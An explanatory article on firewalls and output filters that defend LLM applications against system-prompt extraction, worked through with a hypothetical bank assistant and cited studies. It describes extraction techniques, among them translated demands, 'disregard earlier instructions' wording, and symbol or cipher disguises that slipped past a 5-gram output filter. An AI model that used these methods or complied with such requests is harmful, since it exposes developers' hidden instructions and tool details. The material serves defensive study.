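# Application firewalls and error handling as defences against prompt extraction from LLM applications

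## What an LLM application hides, and what a firewall around it does

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment. Companies turn LLMs into products such as customer-service assistants largely by writing instructions in ordinary language and placing them before the user's input. These instructions, which users do not see, are called the system prompt. Prompt extraction means using ordinary requests to get an application to disclose its system prompt or other hidden configuration, word for word or in substance.

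Several defences against extraction run outside the model and together make up an application firewall. A developer configures these checks for one application, and they allow, change or block requests and replies. An input filter checks a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks a reply before it reaches the user or another program.

The example throughout is a hypothetical bank that runs a support assistant on its website. The system prompt allows the assistant to waive up to $75 in fees per customer per year. It also describes two tools, one that looks up the fees on an account and one that refunds a fee, and lists topics the assistant must not discuss: investment advice, pending lawsuits and unannounced branch closures.

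### The path of one request

Suppose a customer writes that a $35 overdraft fee is unfair. The message arrives at a gateway, an ordinary web server that checks the customer's login and counts the account's requests. The gateway also assigns the message to a session, the sequence of requests that the bank attributes to one user and judges together. The input filter then examines the message. If the message passes, the application builds the model's input from the system prompt and tool descriptions, the conversation so far, any help pages found by a search, and the new message, in that order.

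In this case, the model first outputs a structured request to run the fee-lookup tool. The application's code runs the tool and appends the result to the text. The model continues from there, perhaps with a second request to refund the $35, and finally writes a message to the customer. The output filter checks that message, and the customer reads whatever gets through. A careful bank also checks the tool requests, since hidden text can leak through a tool's parameters as easily as through a chat reply.

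So the bank has more to hide than its instructions. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page for developers, uses "hidden context" for everything in the assembled text that end users should not see, including retrieved policy documents and the names and parameters of tools. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, adds user roles, permission models and workflows.

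### Why an instruction to keep a secret is not access control

A conventional program checks who is asking and never fetches records the user is not permitted to see. In the bank's assistant, the model's input already contains the fee-waiver limit before the model starts writing. A line in the system prompt that forbids disclosure only adds another sentence to that input. Markers separate the developer's part from the user's, and model makers train their models to give the developer's part more weight. But both parts reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the training produces only a tendency, which the right request can overcome.

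Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, calls the flaw architectural because instructions and data share one channel and LLMs have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Parameterised queries are the standard defence against SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form is run as a database command. The developer writes the command in advance with blanks for the user's input, and the database treats whatever fills them as data. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generative AI Security* that this defence carries over badly to LLMs because an LLM often has to infer what to do from the same text it is supposed to process, so a developer cannot always separate commands from data. Fixed templates would also remove the flexibility that people use LLMs for.

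There is some evidence of how the secrecy instruction loses. For each token it writes, a model computes how much weight, or attention, to give every earlier token. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, took three small open models and ran 200 extraction queries against 10 system prompts, each with 100 different defensive instructions, which makes 200,000 combinations per model. They then computed a defence attention ratio:

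DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

Here A_def is the average attention on the tokens of the defensive instruction, and A_adv is the average attention on the tokens of the attacker's query. Successful extractions clustered at lower values of the ratio than failed ones, and this difference was present from the first token of the reply.

Their explanation is that a model about to answer a message scores the earlier text by how well it matches what comes next, and the message it is answering tends to match best. In Mistral-7B, one of the three models, the mean score in successful attacks (counting only scores of zero or above) was 0.62 for the query and 0.52 for the defence. The next step, the softmax, is exponential and turns that small lead into a large one. This is a correlation, in models of seven or eight billion parameters, and it does not prove that lost attention causes the leak, but it does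 make it less surprising that stern wording so often fails.

### Verbatim text, paraphrase and single facts

Successful extraction from the bank's assistant can produce three forms of output, and a filter that works against one may be useless against another.

The assistant may print all or part of its system prompt word for word. A verbatim leak is the easiest kind to recognise, because a program with a copy of the prompt can search each reply for text from it.

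The model may instead reveal the prompt's substance in other words, such as a summary or a Portuguese translation. A paraphrase can convey every rule in the prompt while sharing almost no phrases with it. Yang and colleagues saw this when they tested their own defence, AREA, which adds a trained string of numbers to the model's input to draw its attention back to the defensive instruction. They let an automated attacker revise its queries over 90 rounds and kept the candidates closest to the true prompt, a selection no outsider could make without already having the prompt. Similarity in meaning rose over the rounds, but the leaked material was mostly paraphrases and high-level restatements.

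The assistant may instead give away a single fact, such as that the yearly limit is $75, that a refund tool exists, or that branch closures are off limits. Such a fact can be as short as a number or a "yes". Customers can also learn some facts without being told them. If the assistant refunds $75 and declines $76, the customer has learned the limit. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns that even if the prompt's exact wording stays hidden, attackers will almost certainly work out many of the restrictions by sending messages and watching the results. (OWASP is an open community that publishes widely used rankings of software security risks.)

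Simple questions can reveal some of what an LLM application hides. Akamai, which sells an LLM firewall, put single, simple questions to public assistants on more than 170 websites, without using tricks or trying to extract a system prompt. By its count, success rates were 85% for questions about what the assistant could do, 54% for whether it could search a knowledge base, 45% for whether it could act through connected tools, and 40% for what it must refuse.

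The 85% is hardly evidence of leaks, because a good assistant should tell users what it can do. For the tool question, "succeeded" covers any proper answer, including a denial. Only 24% of those answers admitted to having tools, or roughly one in nine of the replies that Akamai reviewed. The 40% on refusals is more telling, because the bank in the example wants to keep its list of forbidden topics secret. Akamai calls its results a lower bound because a real attacker would keep the conversation going, and that seems fair.

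### How the firewall differs from older filters

Web application firewalls existed long before LLMs. In *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*, an early product announcement from a company that sells firewalls for both conventional and LLM applications, Molteni uses a bank to explain how the two kinds of application differ. A conventional banking site offers a set of defined operations, such as showing a balance or making a transfer, each with its own address. Its owner can secure the site by controlling which operations those addresses accept. An LLM assistant accepts any sentence in any language through a single address, and can answer the same question differently each time.

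Zhu and colleagues expect rule-based filters on prompts and replies, such as lists of bad phrases, to often miss attacks and block harmless text, because attackers can phrase or disguise a request in too many ways. Many attacks still work when translated or deliberately misspelled. They conclude that a useful filter needs some machine learning of its own, and so shares some of the brittleness of the application it protects.

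Cloudflare's design follows that line. A planned classifier would score every prompt from 1 to 99, with 1 for those most likely to be attempts to hijack the model. Customers would write rules that combine the score with other signals, such as the likelihood that the sender is a bot. When Molteni wrote, Cloudflare was already selling rules that scanned replies for credit card numbers and API keys (the passwords that programs use with each other).

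Neither part, as described, would detect the bank's leak, because the sentence "I can waive up to $75 a year" contains no card number or key. General moderation of harmful content would miss it as well, because it sorts text into categories such as hate, sexual content and violence, and a polite question about the assistant's rules fits none of them. Yang and colleagues note that many extraction queries look like benign requests and lack the telltale commands found in other attacks on LLMs.

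The bank's firewall therefore has to be set up for this particular application, with the text of the system prompt, the names of the tools, the forbidden topics and some idea of what customers normally ask. Zhu and colleagues similarly conclude that the developer has to specify an application's security needs, because model makers train for values that they take to be universal and cannot foresee what each application needs. Commercial products have moved in this direction. Meiri writes that Akamai's firewall checks both prompts and replies against policies that each customer sets for its own application, and that it can monitor, modify or deny whatever it detects, as the customer chooses.

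### Counting a filter's mistakes

Three numbers describe how well such a filter does. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 10,000 requests in a week, of which 100 are extraction attempts, and the input filter produces these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction attempts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

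Recall is the share of extraction attempts that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are extraction attempts, here 90 of 189, or about 48%. The same measures apply to an output filter, with replies in place of requests.

Recall and the false positive rate look excellent in this example, and yet more than half of the customers whom the filter stops have done nothing wrong. The reason is that attacks are rare. If p is the share of requests that are attacks, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

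precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

The same filter's precision falls to about 8% if one request in a thousand is an attack instead of one in a hundred. A vendor that tests the filter on a collection made up half of attacks will report a precision of about 99%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the share of attacks in the traffic is also known.

### How often deployed applications leak

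The largest count of leaks in working products comes from Yang and colleagues. They tested 1,200 publicly accessible applications, 200 from each of six platforms where developers build and host assistants: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. Within each platform, they stratified the sample by popularity, function and category. They gathered extraction queries that security communities had published and sent each query to each application ten times, because the same query can fail on one attempt and work on the next.

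Checking the results was the hard part because the true prompts are secret. The team asked developers for confirmation where they had left contact details. Elsewhere, the team required the suspected prompt to appear in at least seven of the ten replies with consistent meaning, and two researchers then had to confirm the leak independently. This rule rejects a genuine prompt that appears in only three of the ten replies, even though that would be enough for an attacker. It could also accept a false prompt if the model repeatedly invents the same plausible text, though two attentive reviewers would probably catch some of those cases.

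Across the six platforms, 1,064 of 1,200 applications leaked, or just under 89%. The rate on individual platforms ranged from 81% to 93.5%.

About 52% of the leaking applications already had defensive instructions in their prompts, some of which described the prompt as confidential, so such instructions are not enough to prevent leaks. It is harder to tell from this figure how much they help, because we would also need to know what share of the 136 applications that did not leak had them. The paper's laboratory comparison of defences, which a later section draws on, is better evidence on that question.

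Every leaked prompt revealed the application's task and operating rules, in what the researchers judged to be enough detail to reconstruct or clone what it does. More sensitive material was much rarer. Workflow information, such as how an application calls its tools, appeared in 5.1% of cases, content from private documents in 4.7%, and developers' personal details in 2.9%. Access secrets such as API keys appeared in 1.6%, which would be about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had written the key for a mapping service into the system prompt, and cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers.

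These figures are limited as evidence about firewalls because the measurement does not report how many of the 1,200 applications ran external filters. Filters may have failed or been absent. The sample also comes from hosting platforms, where one person can publish an assistant in an afternoon. A bank with its own gateway and security staff could have a leak rate well below 81%, but no comparable count covers such applications.

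### Whether a prompt deserves protection

In its 2025 entry, OWASP advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or as a security control. The real risk, in OWASP's view, is what the prompt reveals about the application's design, not the disclosure of its text. For example, the prompt may reveal a password stored where the model can read it, or a permission check left to the model's judgement. One of OWASP's illustrations is a banking chatbot whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Attackers who learn the limit then get round it, which can only happen if nothing outside the model enforces it. In the example here, the refund tool's code should refuse any refund over $75, whatever the model requests.

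OWASP (2026) kept this position but broadened the entry in the new edition of its list, released in August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy text as well as the prompt. It treats exposure mainly as a way to make other attacks worse, with severity ranging from informational to critical. Developers should assume that outsiders can discover all hidden context. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, reports the advice to keep credentials and tokens out of hidden context and never to rely on it alone to enforce authorisation.

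Many developers see this differently, because the prompt is what they made. Yang and colleagues call system prompts a critical form of intellectual property and compare them to the core program logic of traditional software. F5's *Module 7*, training material from another security vendor, compares a leak to the disclosure of sensitive source code. The comparison is strongest for an assistant in the GPT Store or on Poe, where the prompt may be most of the product and a competitor who has it can copy the product the same day. Yang and colleagues wrote to 368 developers about their leaks, and many who answered were surprised because they had assumed that users could not get at the text.

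The platforms also differ on whether to treat prompt leaks as vulnerabilities. All six acknowledged the reports, but only Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as vulnerabilities, of medium severity. OpenAI's published policy is that model safety problems "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because nobody can fix them one by one like ordinary bugs.

The two camps are mostly addressing different problems. OWASP's argument is about security, and there it seems right, because with leak rates above 80%, a control that depends on the prompt staying secret offers little protection. The argument is less relevant to a developer worried about copycats, for whom a filter that stops most casual extraction may be worthwhile even though a determined rival will get through. The 2025 entry doesn't reject filters either. It recommends inspecting the model's output with an independent system rather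 than relying on instructions in the prompt.

A leaked prompt can also matter for security, even if it contains no password. Yang and colleagues cite a disclosed vulnerability in the coding agent Windsurf, in which attackers could use information from a leaked prompt to abuse a poorly protected web-reading tool and steal configuration files. OWASP would reasonably blame the tool, but the leak could help attackers find it.

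The bank's unannounced branch closures should not be in the prompt. The $75 limit can stay if the refund tool enforces it, though a leak would still cost the bank some money because more customers would ask for the full amount. The assistant needs the tool descriptions to work, but they would also be useful to an attacker, so a firewall is most useful for protecting them.

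## Filters on incoming requests

An input filter judges a message before the model has written anything, so it looks for signs that the sender wants a leak. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied attacks from an online game in which players try to get a password out of a model. In *Gandalf the Red*, they warn that testing for malicious intent can make a defence look better than it is, because the defence may stop obvious attempts that would have failed anyway and miss subtle ones that work.

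Four messages to the bank's assistant show how the designs differ. The first bluntly demands that the assistant print its instructions, and the second makes the same demand in Portuguese. The third politely asks which kinds of request the assistant must refuse. The fourth comes from a genuine customer who wants the instructions for disputing a card payment. The bank wants to block both demands and let the customer's message through, but it is less clear what it should do about the polite question. The outcomes below are predictions from how each filter works, not measurements.

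### Keyword and pattern rules

The simplest filter compares each message with a list of forbidden words and patterns. It blocks any message that contains a match and passes the rest to the model unchanged. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the wording that such a list would have to cover. Explicit extraction requests tend to combine a verb such as "print" or "reveal" with a phrase such as "system prompt" or "hidden rules", or to tell the model to disregard earlier instructions.

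Suppose a bank blocks any message to its chatbot that contains the word "instructions". This stops an attacker who directly asks for the chatbot's instructions, but it also stops a customer who asks how to dispute a payment and happens to use the word. The bank could block only messages in which a verb like "show" precedes "instructions", but a customer could easily write "show me the instructions for disputing a payment". Blocking only "your instructions" would let that message through, but would stop a customer who writes "I followed your instructions and was charged anyway". Each narrower rule also gives attackers more ways to phrase their request without being blocked.

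The Portuguese demand gets past all of these rules until someone adds Portuguese patterns, and the bank must then do the same for every other language the model can read. The polite question also gets past them, because it contains no word that a bank could sensibly forbid. Nayan and colleagues also describe implicit extraction requests, which get the model to complete a template, keep repeating a passage or explain its behaviour in a way that requires quoting its instructions. Many of these would also get past a word list.

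Rules are still useful for blocking a few strings. They need almost no compute, and staff can see exactly which rule stopped a message. The internal name of the bank's refund tool is a good string to block, since customers have no reason to type it and anyone who does has probably seen a leak already.

### Classifiers that score risk

A classifier learns from examples instead of following a list. Nayan and colleagues use one as the first stage of AdvGuard, their detection system. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a small open language model, on collections of extraction prompts. The classifier scores each message separately, from 0 to 1, for the risk of an extraction attempt, and the filter blocks any message that scores above 0.8. Harmless messages typically scored between 0.05 and 0.40. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also block more harmless messages.

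Because the score depends on the whole message, a classifier can tell the blunt demand from the customer's question even though both contain "instructions". It is less certain to catch the Portuguese demand. The AdvGuard tests used only English prompts, and *Proxy Barrier* (Ribeiro, Brito and colleagues, 2025) notes that PromptGuard 2, a small classifier from Meta, is less effective in multilingual settings. The polite question about refusals would probably score low, since it looks more like ordinary customer traffic than like any prompt in a collection of attacks.

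The performance of such a classifier depends heavily on the test. Nayan and colleagues ran AdvGuard's classifier without the later stages on five mixtures of published datasets, with one attack for every nine harmless queries. It caught at least 95% of the attacks and wrongly flagged no more than 1.2% of the harmless queries. In a separate experiment on three collections of conversations, the classifier alone caught only 69% of the attacks, and its false positive rate ranged from 1.9% to 18.3%.

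The paper attributes the lower recall to attacks that spread over several queries, each of which looks innocent by itself. That seems plausible, but it does not explain the false positives. The worst false positive rate came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, which is the closest of the three to what a deployed assistant receives. If one message in a hundred is an attack, as in the bank's example week, 69% recall and an 18.3% false positive rate give a precision below 4%, so the bank would stop more than 25 innocent messages for each attack it caught.

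### Why injection detectors miss extraction requests

Most ready-made classifiers target prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the application's instructions and makes the model do something else. These classifiers may not cover extraction. Nayan and colleagues treat the two as separate goals, since injection techniques can help with extraction but success at one does not establish success at the other.

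Pfister and colleagues divide an attack into a payload, which is what the attacker wants the model to do, and a trigger, which is whatever helps persuade the model to do it. Triggers include commands to ignore earlier instructions, role-play and disguised spelling, and they make many attacks recognisable. An extraction request may not need a trigger, because the system prompt is already part of the model's input, and repeating or summarising earlier text is among the most common things people ask models to do. A request to go over everything so far doesn't override any instructions, and a customer halfway through a long complaint might send the same request.

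Yang and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a leading detector of prompt injection, on the attack queries in LeakBench, their benchmark for defences against extraction. They used the published version without retraining it. LeakBench has 600 attack queries, 200 for each of three open models. Some come from security communities, some follow handcrafted attacks in earlier papers, and others were generated by PLeak, a program that automatically searches for effective wording. DataSentinel detected only 38.3% of the queries, or about 230.

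Yang and colleagues attribute the result to this mismatch between injection and extraction. Two of the missed queries they print fit this explanation well, since they only ask the model to read out or go over what it has already seen. But a third tells the model to bypass all earlier prompts, which an injection detector should recognise, so the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues also do not report a false positive rate or break the misses down by type of attack.

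The obvious remedy is to train on extraction requests, as Nayan and colleagues did. Training data from the application itself may also help. *Fence* (2026) describes a method for training small filters for a single application. For its injection filter, the people responsible for the application first define what counts as an attack. Half of the 500 unsafe training examples follow that definition, and the other half are general injections, so that the filter still recognises those too. A bank could put requests for its tool descriptions in the first half. Even so, a classifier will do best on attacks like those in its training set. PromptGuard 2, for instance, caught only about 35% of the queries from one automated attack that a later section describes.

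### Allow-lists of topics and intents

The bank can use an allow-list of topics people may ask the assistant about, such as fees, cards, payments and opening hours, instead of describing attacks. The filter, usually a language model or a smaller classifier, compares each message with the list. A message that fits an entry goes through, and any other message gets a standard reply that the assistant cannot help with that.

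This blocks both demands for the instructions because neither is about banking, so the filter doesn't have to recognise them as attacks. It blocks the Portuguese version only if the classifier understands Portuguese. The customer with the disputed payment gets through because disputes are on the list. Whether the polite question gets through depends on whether the bank decides to include questions about the assistant itself.

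*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for LLM agents in commercial use, compares allow-lists with block-lists of forbidden intents:

| Filter | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37 | 249 |
| With allow-list | 37 | 99 |
| With allow-list, after iteration | 36 | 47 |
| Block-list | 87 | 488 |
| Allow-list and block-list | 82 | 20 |

The allow-list cut wrong approvals by more than half without blocking any more legitimate requests, and iterating on it halved them again. The block-list produced more wrong approvals and more wrong blocks than the baseline. That makes sense, because whoever writes a block-list has to anticipate everything an attacker might want, while the bank already knows what it wants to offer. Using both lists gave the fewest wrong approvals, with 27 fewer than the iterated allow-list but 46 more wrong blocks. Pfister and colleagues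 predict this trade-off when a system blocks whatever any one of its filters would block: security improves, but the system probably gets worse for legitimate users.

These results are encouraging, but outsiders cannot reproduce them exactly. The authors withhold their production prompt for security reasons, and they generated some of their benchmark examples with AI. Pfister and colleagues also found that narrower applications are generally easier to defend. However, they narrowed the applications through the system prompt, so their result is better evidence for restricting the topic than for using a separate filter to do it.

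*Fence* shows how hard it can be for a filter to learn the limits of a topic. Its off-topic filter, which builds on the small model Gemma-3-1B, reached 76% accuracy on a test of 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic queries, slightly below the 77% that a filter would score by letting everything through. Macro F1 is a better measure here because it gives both kinds of query equal weight, even though off-topic ones are rarer. It is the average of the F1 scores for on-topic and off-topic queries, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The filter's macro F1 was 0.66, against 0.44 for letting everything through. Gemma-3-1B without the special training also scored 0.44, with 77% accuracy, which suggests that it flagged almost no queries. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a far larger model, scored 0.45.

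Injection was easier to learn to detect than off-topic requests. With training data from a plain LLM prompt instead of the *Fence* method, the injection filter scored 0.86 and the off-topic filter 0.45. This may be because people's questions often span more than one topic. A customer who asks whether an overdraft fee is tax-deductible is asking about both a fee and tax, and two of the bank's employees could reasonably disagree about whether the assistant should answer.

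A more serious weakness of allow-lists is that an attacker can extract parts of the prompt while staying on topic. Someone who asks what rule the assistant is applying to an overdraft fee is asking about fees, and the truthful answer includes the $75 limit. A better classifier won't fix this, because the message is on an allowed topic.

### A second model as a probe

Ribeiro and colleagues propose Proxy Barrier, a defence that has a second model, the proxy, copy the message instead of classifying it. The proxy receives the message and the conversation so far, and its only task is to repeat the message word for word. A program then compares the copy with the original. If they match closely enough, the message goes on to the protected model; otherwise, the filter blocks it. The idea is that a message that can make the protected model deviate from its instructions will also make the proxy deviate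 from copying.

The comparison uses ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap between texts. If the message has m words, the copy has n words, and the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both has L words, then

score = 2L / (m + n).

The filter passes messages that score at least 0.95. In a 20-word message, changing one word gives a score of 38/40, or 0.95, so the message still passes. In a ten-word message, changing one word gives 0.90, so the filter blocks it. The rule therefore allows fewer copying errors in short messages, which are common in customer service.

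The filter's performance depends heavily on the choice of proxy. GPT-4 and Gemini 2 Flash copied everything faithfully, including attacks, and so gave no protection. The smallest Llama 3 model copied so poorly that it stopped 84.7% of harmless messages. The best proxy was the largest Llama 3 model, Llama-3-405B, which stopped 19.0% of harmless messages and nearly eliminated leaks when Ribeiro and colleagues put it in front of GPT-4 and Gemini 2 Flash. These models are old, and current ones may well copy as faithfully as GPT-4 did, so a bank would have to look for a proxy that copies harmless messages but fails to copy attacks.

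Ribeiro and colleagues report an effectiveness of up to 98.8%, which is easy to misread. They paired 1,000 system prompts with attack requests and followed each attack with a polite second attempt. The 98.8% is the fall in complete leaks from Llama-3-405B when the proxy works together with a defensive prompt, which adds refusal instructions and marks the boundaries of the system prompt with tags. The separate results look like this:

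| Defence | Complete leaks | Leaks of roughly 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 44.6% |
| Defensive prompt only | 1.3% | 17.2% |
| Proxy only | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Both | 0.4% | 4.4% |

The defensive prompt alone prevented 96% of the complete leaks, and the proxy alone prevented 68%. The evidence for the proxy is stronger in the last column, where adding it to the defensive prompt cut leaks from 17.2% to 4.4%.

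The false positive rate is also uncertain. The 19% comes from 1,000 single requests, but the same proxy blocked none of 50 harmless conversations of up to 20 turns. The team suggests that conversation history helps the proxy avoid false positives, but it also blocked nothing at the first turn, when there was no history, so the kind of message may matter more. The single requests came from a dataset of written tasks, and a model told to copy a task may carry it out instead. The bank would need to test the proxy on its own customers' messages.

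An attacker who knows about the proxy can try to get round it, for example by encoding the demand so that the proxy copies harmless-looking characters and the protected model decodes them. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote 100 such attacks and used GPT-4 to expand them to 800. Of these, 152 succeeded with no defence and 15 succeeded with a Llama-3-8B proxy in place. The team then trained the proxy to obey attacks more readily, which made it better at detecting them. After this training, only one attack succeeded, and the false positive rate fell from 45.8% to 24.5%, so the proxy still flagged about a quarter of harmless requests.

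The bank's proxy should stop a demand that is strong enough to work, in English or Portuguese, without a list of phrases. A weak demand may pass, on the assumption that the protected model will also resist it. Ribeiro and colleagues found that this assumption sometimes fails even when both models are the same, because the protected model has a different system prompt and its output can vary between runs. The message from the customer with the disputed payment should pass if the proxy copies it correctly.

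The polite question about refusals should also pass, since the proxy has no reason to do anything but copy it. The paper calls its method a whitelist, which is a little misleading because the method admits any message that a proxy can copy, whether or not the bank would want it answered. The paper acknowledges that the method does not address attacks that reconstruct a prompt gradually from harmless-looking replies.

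### Whether to stop harmless-looking questions

The Akamai study of public assistants examines questions like the one about refusals. The researchers drew the websites from a Cisco list of 500,000 popular domains. They chose only assistants built on third-party chatbot products because they expected specialist vendors to protect them better than companies building their own. That is a reasonable guess, but the study did not test it, and the sample excludes custom assistants, such as one built by a bank.

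An attempt counted as a success even if the assistant answered no, but every successful reply about knowledge bases was a yes. When Akamai asked whether assistants had access to private or confidential data, 73% of attempts succeeded, and no assistant said it did. Akamai also asked whether the platform could automatically take in material from systems such as support tickets, which would give an attacker a way to plant text. Of the replies, 56% answered the question and 37% of those were yes, or about a fifth of all replies. These results rely on the assistants' own descriptions, and a model can be wrong about what it is connected to.

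Akamai argues that such answers help attackers. An assistant that lists what it must refuse also reveals which wording is likely to trigger a refusal, and an attacker can then write a request that stays just within the limits. The on-topic question about the fee rule shows what such a request could look like. However, a bank reveals very little by admitting that its chatbot does not offer investment advice.

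A sensible test is whether the bank would print the answer on its public help page. "I can't give investment advice" passes, but "I can't discuss branch closures" fails because it suggests that there are closures to discuss. The same question can produce either reply, so filtering the input cannot separate the harmless case from the leak. If the bank blocks the question, it turns away customers who only want to know what the assistant is for.

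Akamai has a commercial interest in a stricter view. Its post recommends runtime protection and presents its Firewall for AI as a way to detect capability probing, tool discovery and attempts to find the assistant's boundaries. The product documentation, *Protect your AI apps*, lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and remote code execution as the dangerous inputs that the firewall blocks, but does not mention this kind of probing. Neither document gives a recall or false positive rate for detecting such probing. The false positive rate would be the more useful figure, since "What can you do?" is a normal way to start a conversation with a chatbot.

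## Filters on outgoing replies

An output filter can compare each reply with a copy of the secret, which would be no help to an input filter. A bank can check whether a reply reveals a fee rule it wants to hide, instead of guessing why the customer asked about fee rules. The same check covers accidental leaks, such as when the assistant explains its own limits to a customer who only wanted a refund.

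The hard part is deciding what counts as giving a rule away when a reply doesn't copy the prompt.

### Exact matches and canary strings

The simplest check searches each reply for the exact text of the secret. This suits short strings such as an API key or the internal name of a refund tool. *Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems* (Khomsky, Maloyan and Nutfullin, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML 2024, a machine-learning security conference, in which each team had to protect a random six-character secret in a system prompt. One layer of defence was a short Python function that received the conversation, the model's reply and the secret. If the secret appeared in the reply, the function could replace it with another random string to mislead the attacker.

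Exact matching works much worse for a whole system prompt. A search for a 600-word prompt finds nothing if the reply leaves out one word.

A canary string avoids this problem without comparing the whole text. The developer puts a random marker in the system prompt, and the filter looks for that marker in every reply. If the marker is 16 random letters and digits, a chance match is practically impossible, so almost every match is a real leak.

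The main weakness of canary checks is that they miss some leaks. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) examines two detection tools, Vigil and Rebuff, that by default put the canary at the start of the system prompt. A model that recites its instructions should then recite the marker first, but sometimes the model repeated the instructions without it. The bank could catch more partial leaks by placing several markers throughout its prompt, but a summary of the prompt or an answer to a single question about fees would still be unlikely to contain any of them.

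Canaries are therefore better at detecting leaks than at preventing them. They require almost no resources, and a match is close to proof that the prompt has leaked. If the bank gave every session its own marker, it might be able to trace a copy of the prompt posted online to the session it came from.

### Counting shared runs of words

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* also suggests searching replies for pieces of the system prompt itself, which removes the dependence on a marker. The usual pieces are n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. Let G₅(x) be the set of 5-grams in a text x. A strict filter blocks reply r, to protect prompt p, whenever

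|G₅(p) ∩ G₅(r)| ≥ 1,

that is, whenever the two texts have at least one run of five words in common.

Suppose the bank also serves British customers, and its system prompt includes the line "Waive card fees up to 40 pounds without asking a supervisor". A text of w words contains w − 4 runs of five, so this line of 11 words contains seven:

- waive card fees up to
- card fees up to 40
- fees up to 40 pounds
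- up to 40 pounds without
- to 40 pounds without asking
- 40 pounds without asking a
- pounds without asking a supervisor

If the filter ignores capital letters and punctuation, it treats four possible replies as follows:

| Reply | Shared 5-grams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "My rule is to waive card fees up to 40 pounds without asking a supervisor." | 7 | Blocked |
| "I can waive card fees up to 40 pounds." | 3 | Blocked |
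| "I can cancel a card charge of 40 pounds or less with no manager's approval." | 0 | Passed |
| "You can spend up to 40 pounds without entering your PIN." | 1 | Blocked |

The third reply reveals the entire rule, but the longest sequence of words it shares with the prompt is "40 pounds". The filter blocks the fourth reply, a harmless answer about a contactless card, because it contains the stock phrase "up to 40 pounds without".

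Changing n does not solve the problem. With n = 8, the harmless reply gets through, but so does the second reply, whose matching run is only seven words long. The paraphrase passes even with n = 3. Catching it would require n = 2, and the filter would then block every reply that mentions 40 pounds.

Stock wording is a bigger problem when the developer asked for it. If the system prompt tells the assistant to end its replies with "Is there anything else I can help you with today?", the filter blocks every reply that ends that way. The bank can avoid this by removing from G₅(p) any run that also appears in its scripted phrases or on its public website. This exemption exposes little secret text, because anyone can already read those words.

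### The 2023 test of a 5-gram filter

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested a strict filter that returned an empty reply whenever the model's output shared even one 5-gram with the prompt. They took prompts from three collections and sent up to 105 differently worded extraction requests for each. They counted an extraction as successful if the attacker's best guess contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order.

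The filter reduced the success rate of these plain requests to 0% on all three models. Without it, the attack had recovered 94.2% of prompts from Vicuna-1.5-13B, 87.5% from GPT-3.5 and 86.0% from GPT-4, averaged over the three collections.

The team then changed the requests so that the model would disguise its output. In one version, the model put a special symbol between the words. In the other, it used a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The attacker could reverse either change afterwards. The team tried these requests on three other models, with the filter in place:

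| Model | Unnatural Instructions | ShareGPT | Awesome ChatGPT Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 0.0% (53.6%) | 0.2% (72.4%) | 0.0% (77.8%) |
| Vicuna-1.3-33B | 34.8% (97.8%) | 24.4% (85.4%) | 46.4% (97.4%) |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 79.8% (99.8%) | 69.2% (91.8%) | 68.0% (94.1%) |

The figures in brackets are for the plain attack without a filter. The filter blocked nearly all prompts on the smallest model, which could not follow the instructions for disguising its output. On the largest model, about 72% of prompts got past the filter on average.

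Zhang and colleagues concluded that no filter could plausibly prevent extraction as models become more capable. The table does not establish this, because it covers only one filter and three models from different families, which differ in more than size. Nearly all the successes also came from attacks that used the symbols, since none of the three models could apply the cipher reliably. A filter that deleted symbols before comparing would probably have stopped most of them.

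The general argument against word-matching filters is stronger than the experiment. An attacker can ask for the prompt in any reversibly altered form that the model can produce, and the filter's developer has to anticipate each one. Translation is one example, since a list of English 5-grams won't match a reply in Japanese. Zhang and colleagues got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal what looked like its system prompt in Japanese, although the same request in English failed. They suspected that Microsoft was filtering verbatim copies.

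The researchers couldn't check that prompt against the original, but they could check the one from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, because a version of it was public. The text they extracted through French closely matched the public version, apart from three missing sentences and one extra. Extracting it through other languages gave the same differences, which suggests that Anthropic had edited the prompt in the meantime.

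Greater capability may not always favour the attacker. A more capable model can also be better at refusing. The team found a correlation of only 0.28 between a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the share of prompts they extracted from it. The filter can also use a capable model, which the experiment did not test.

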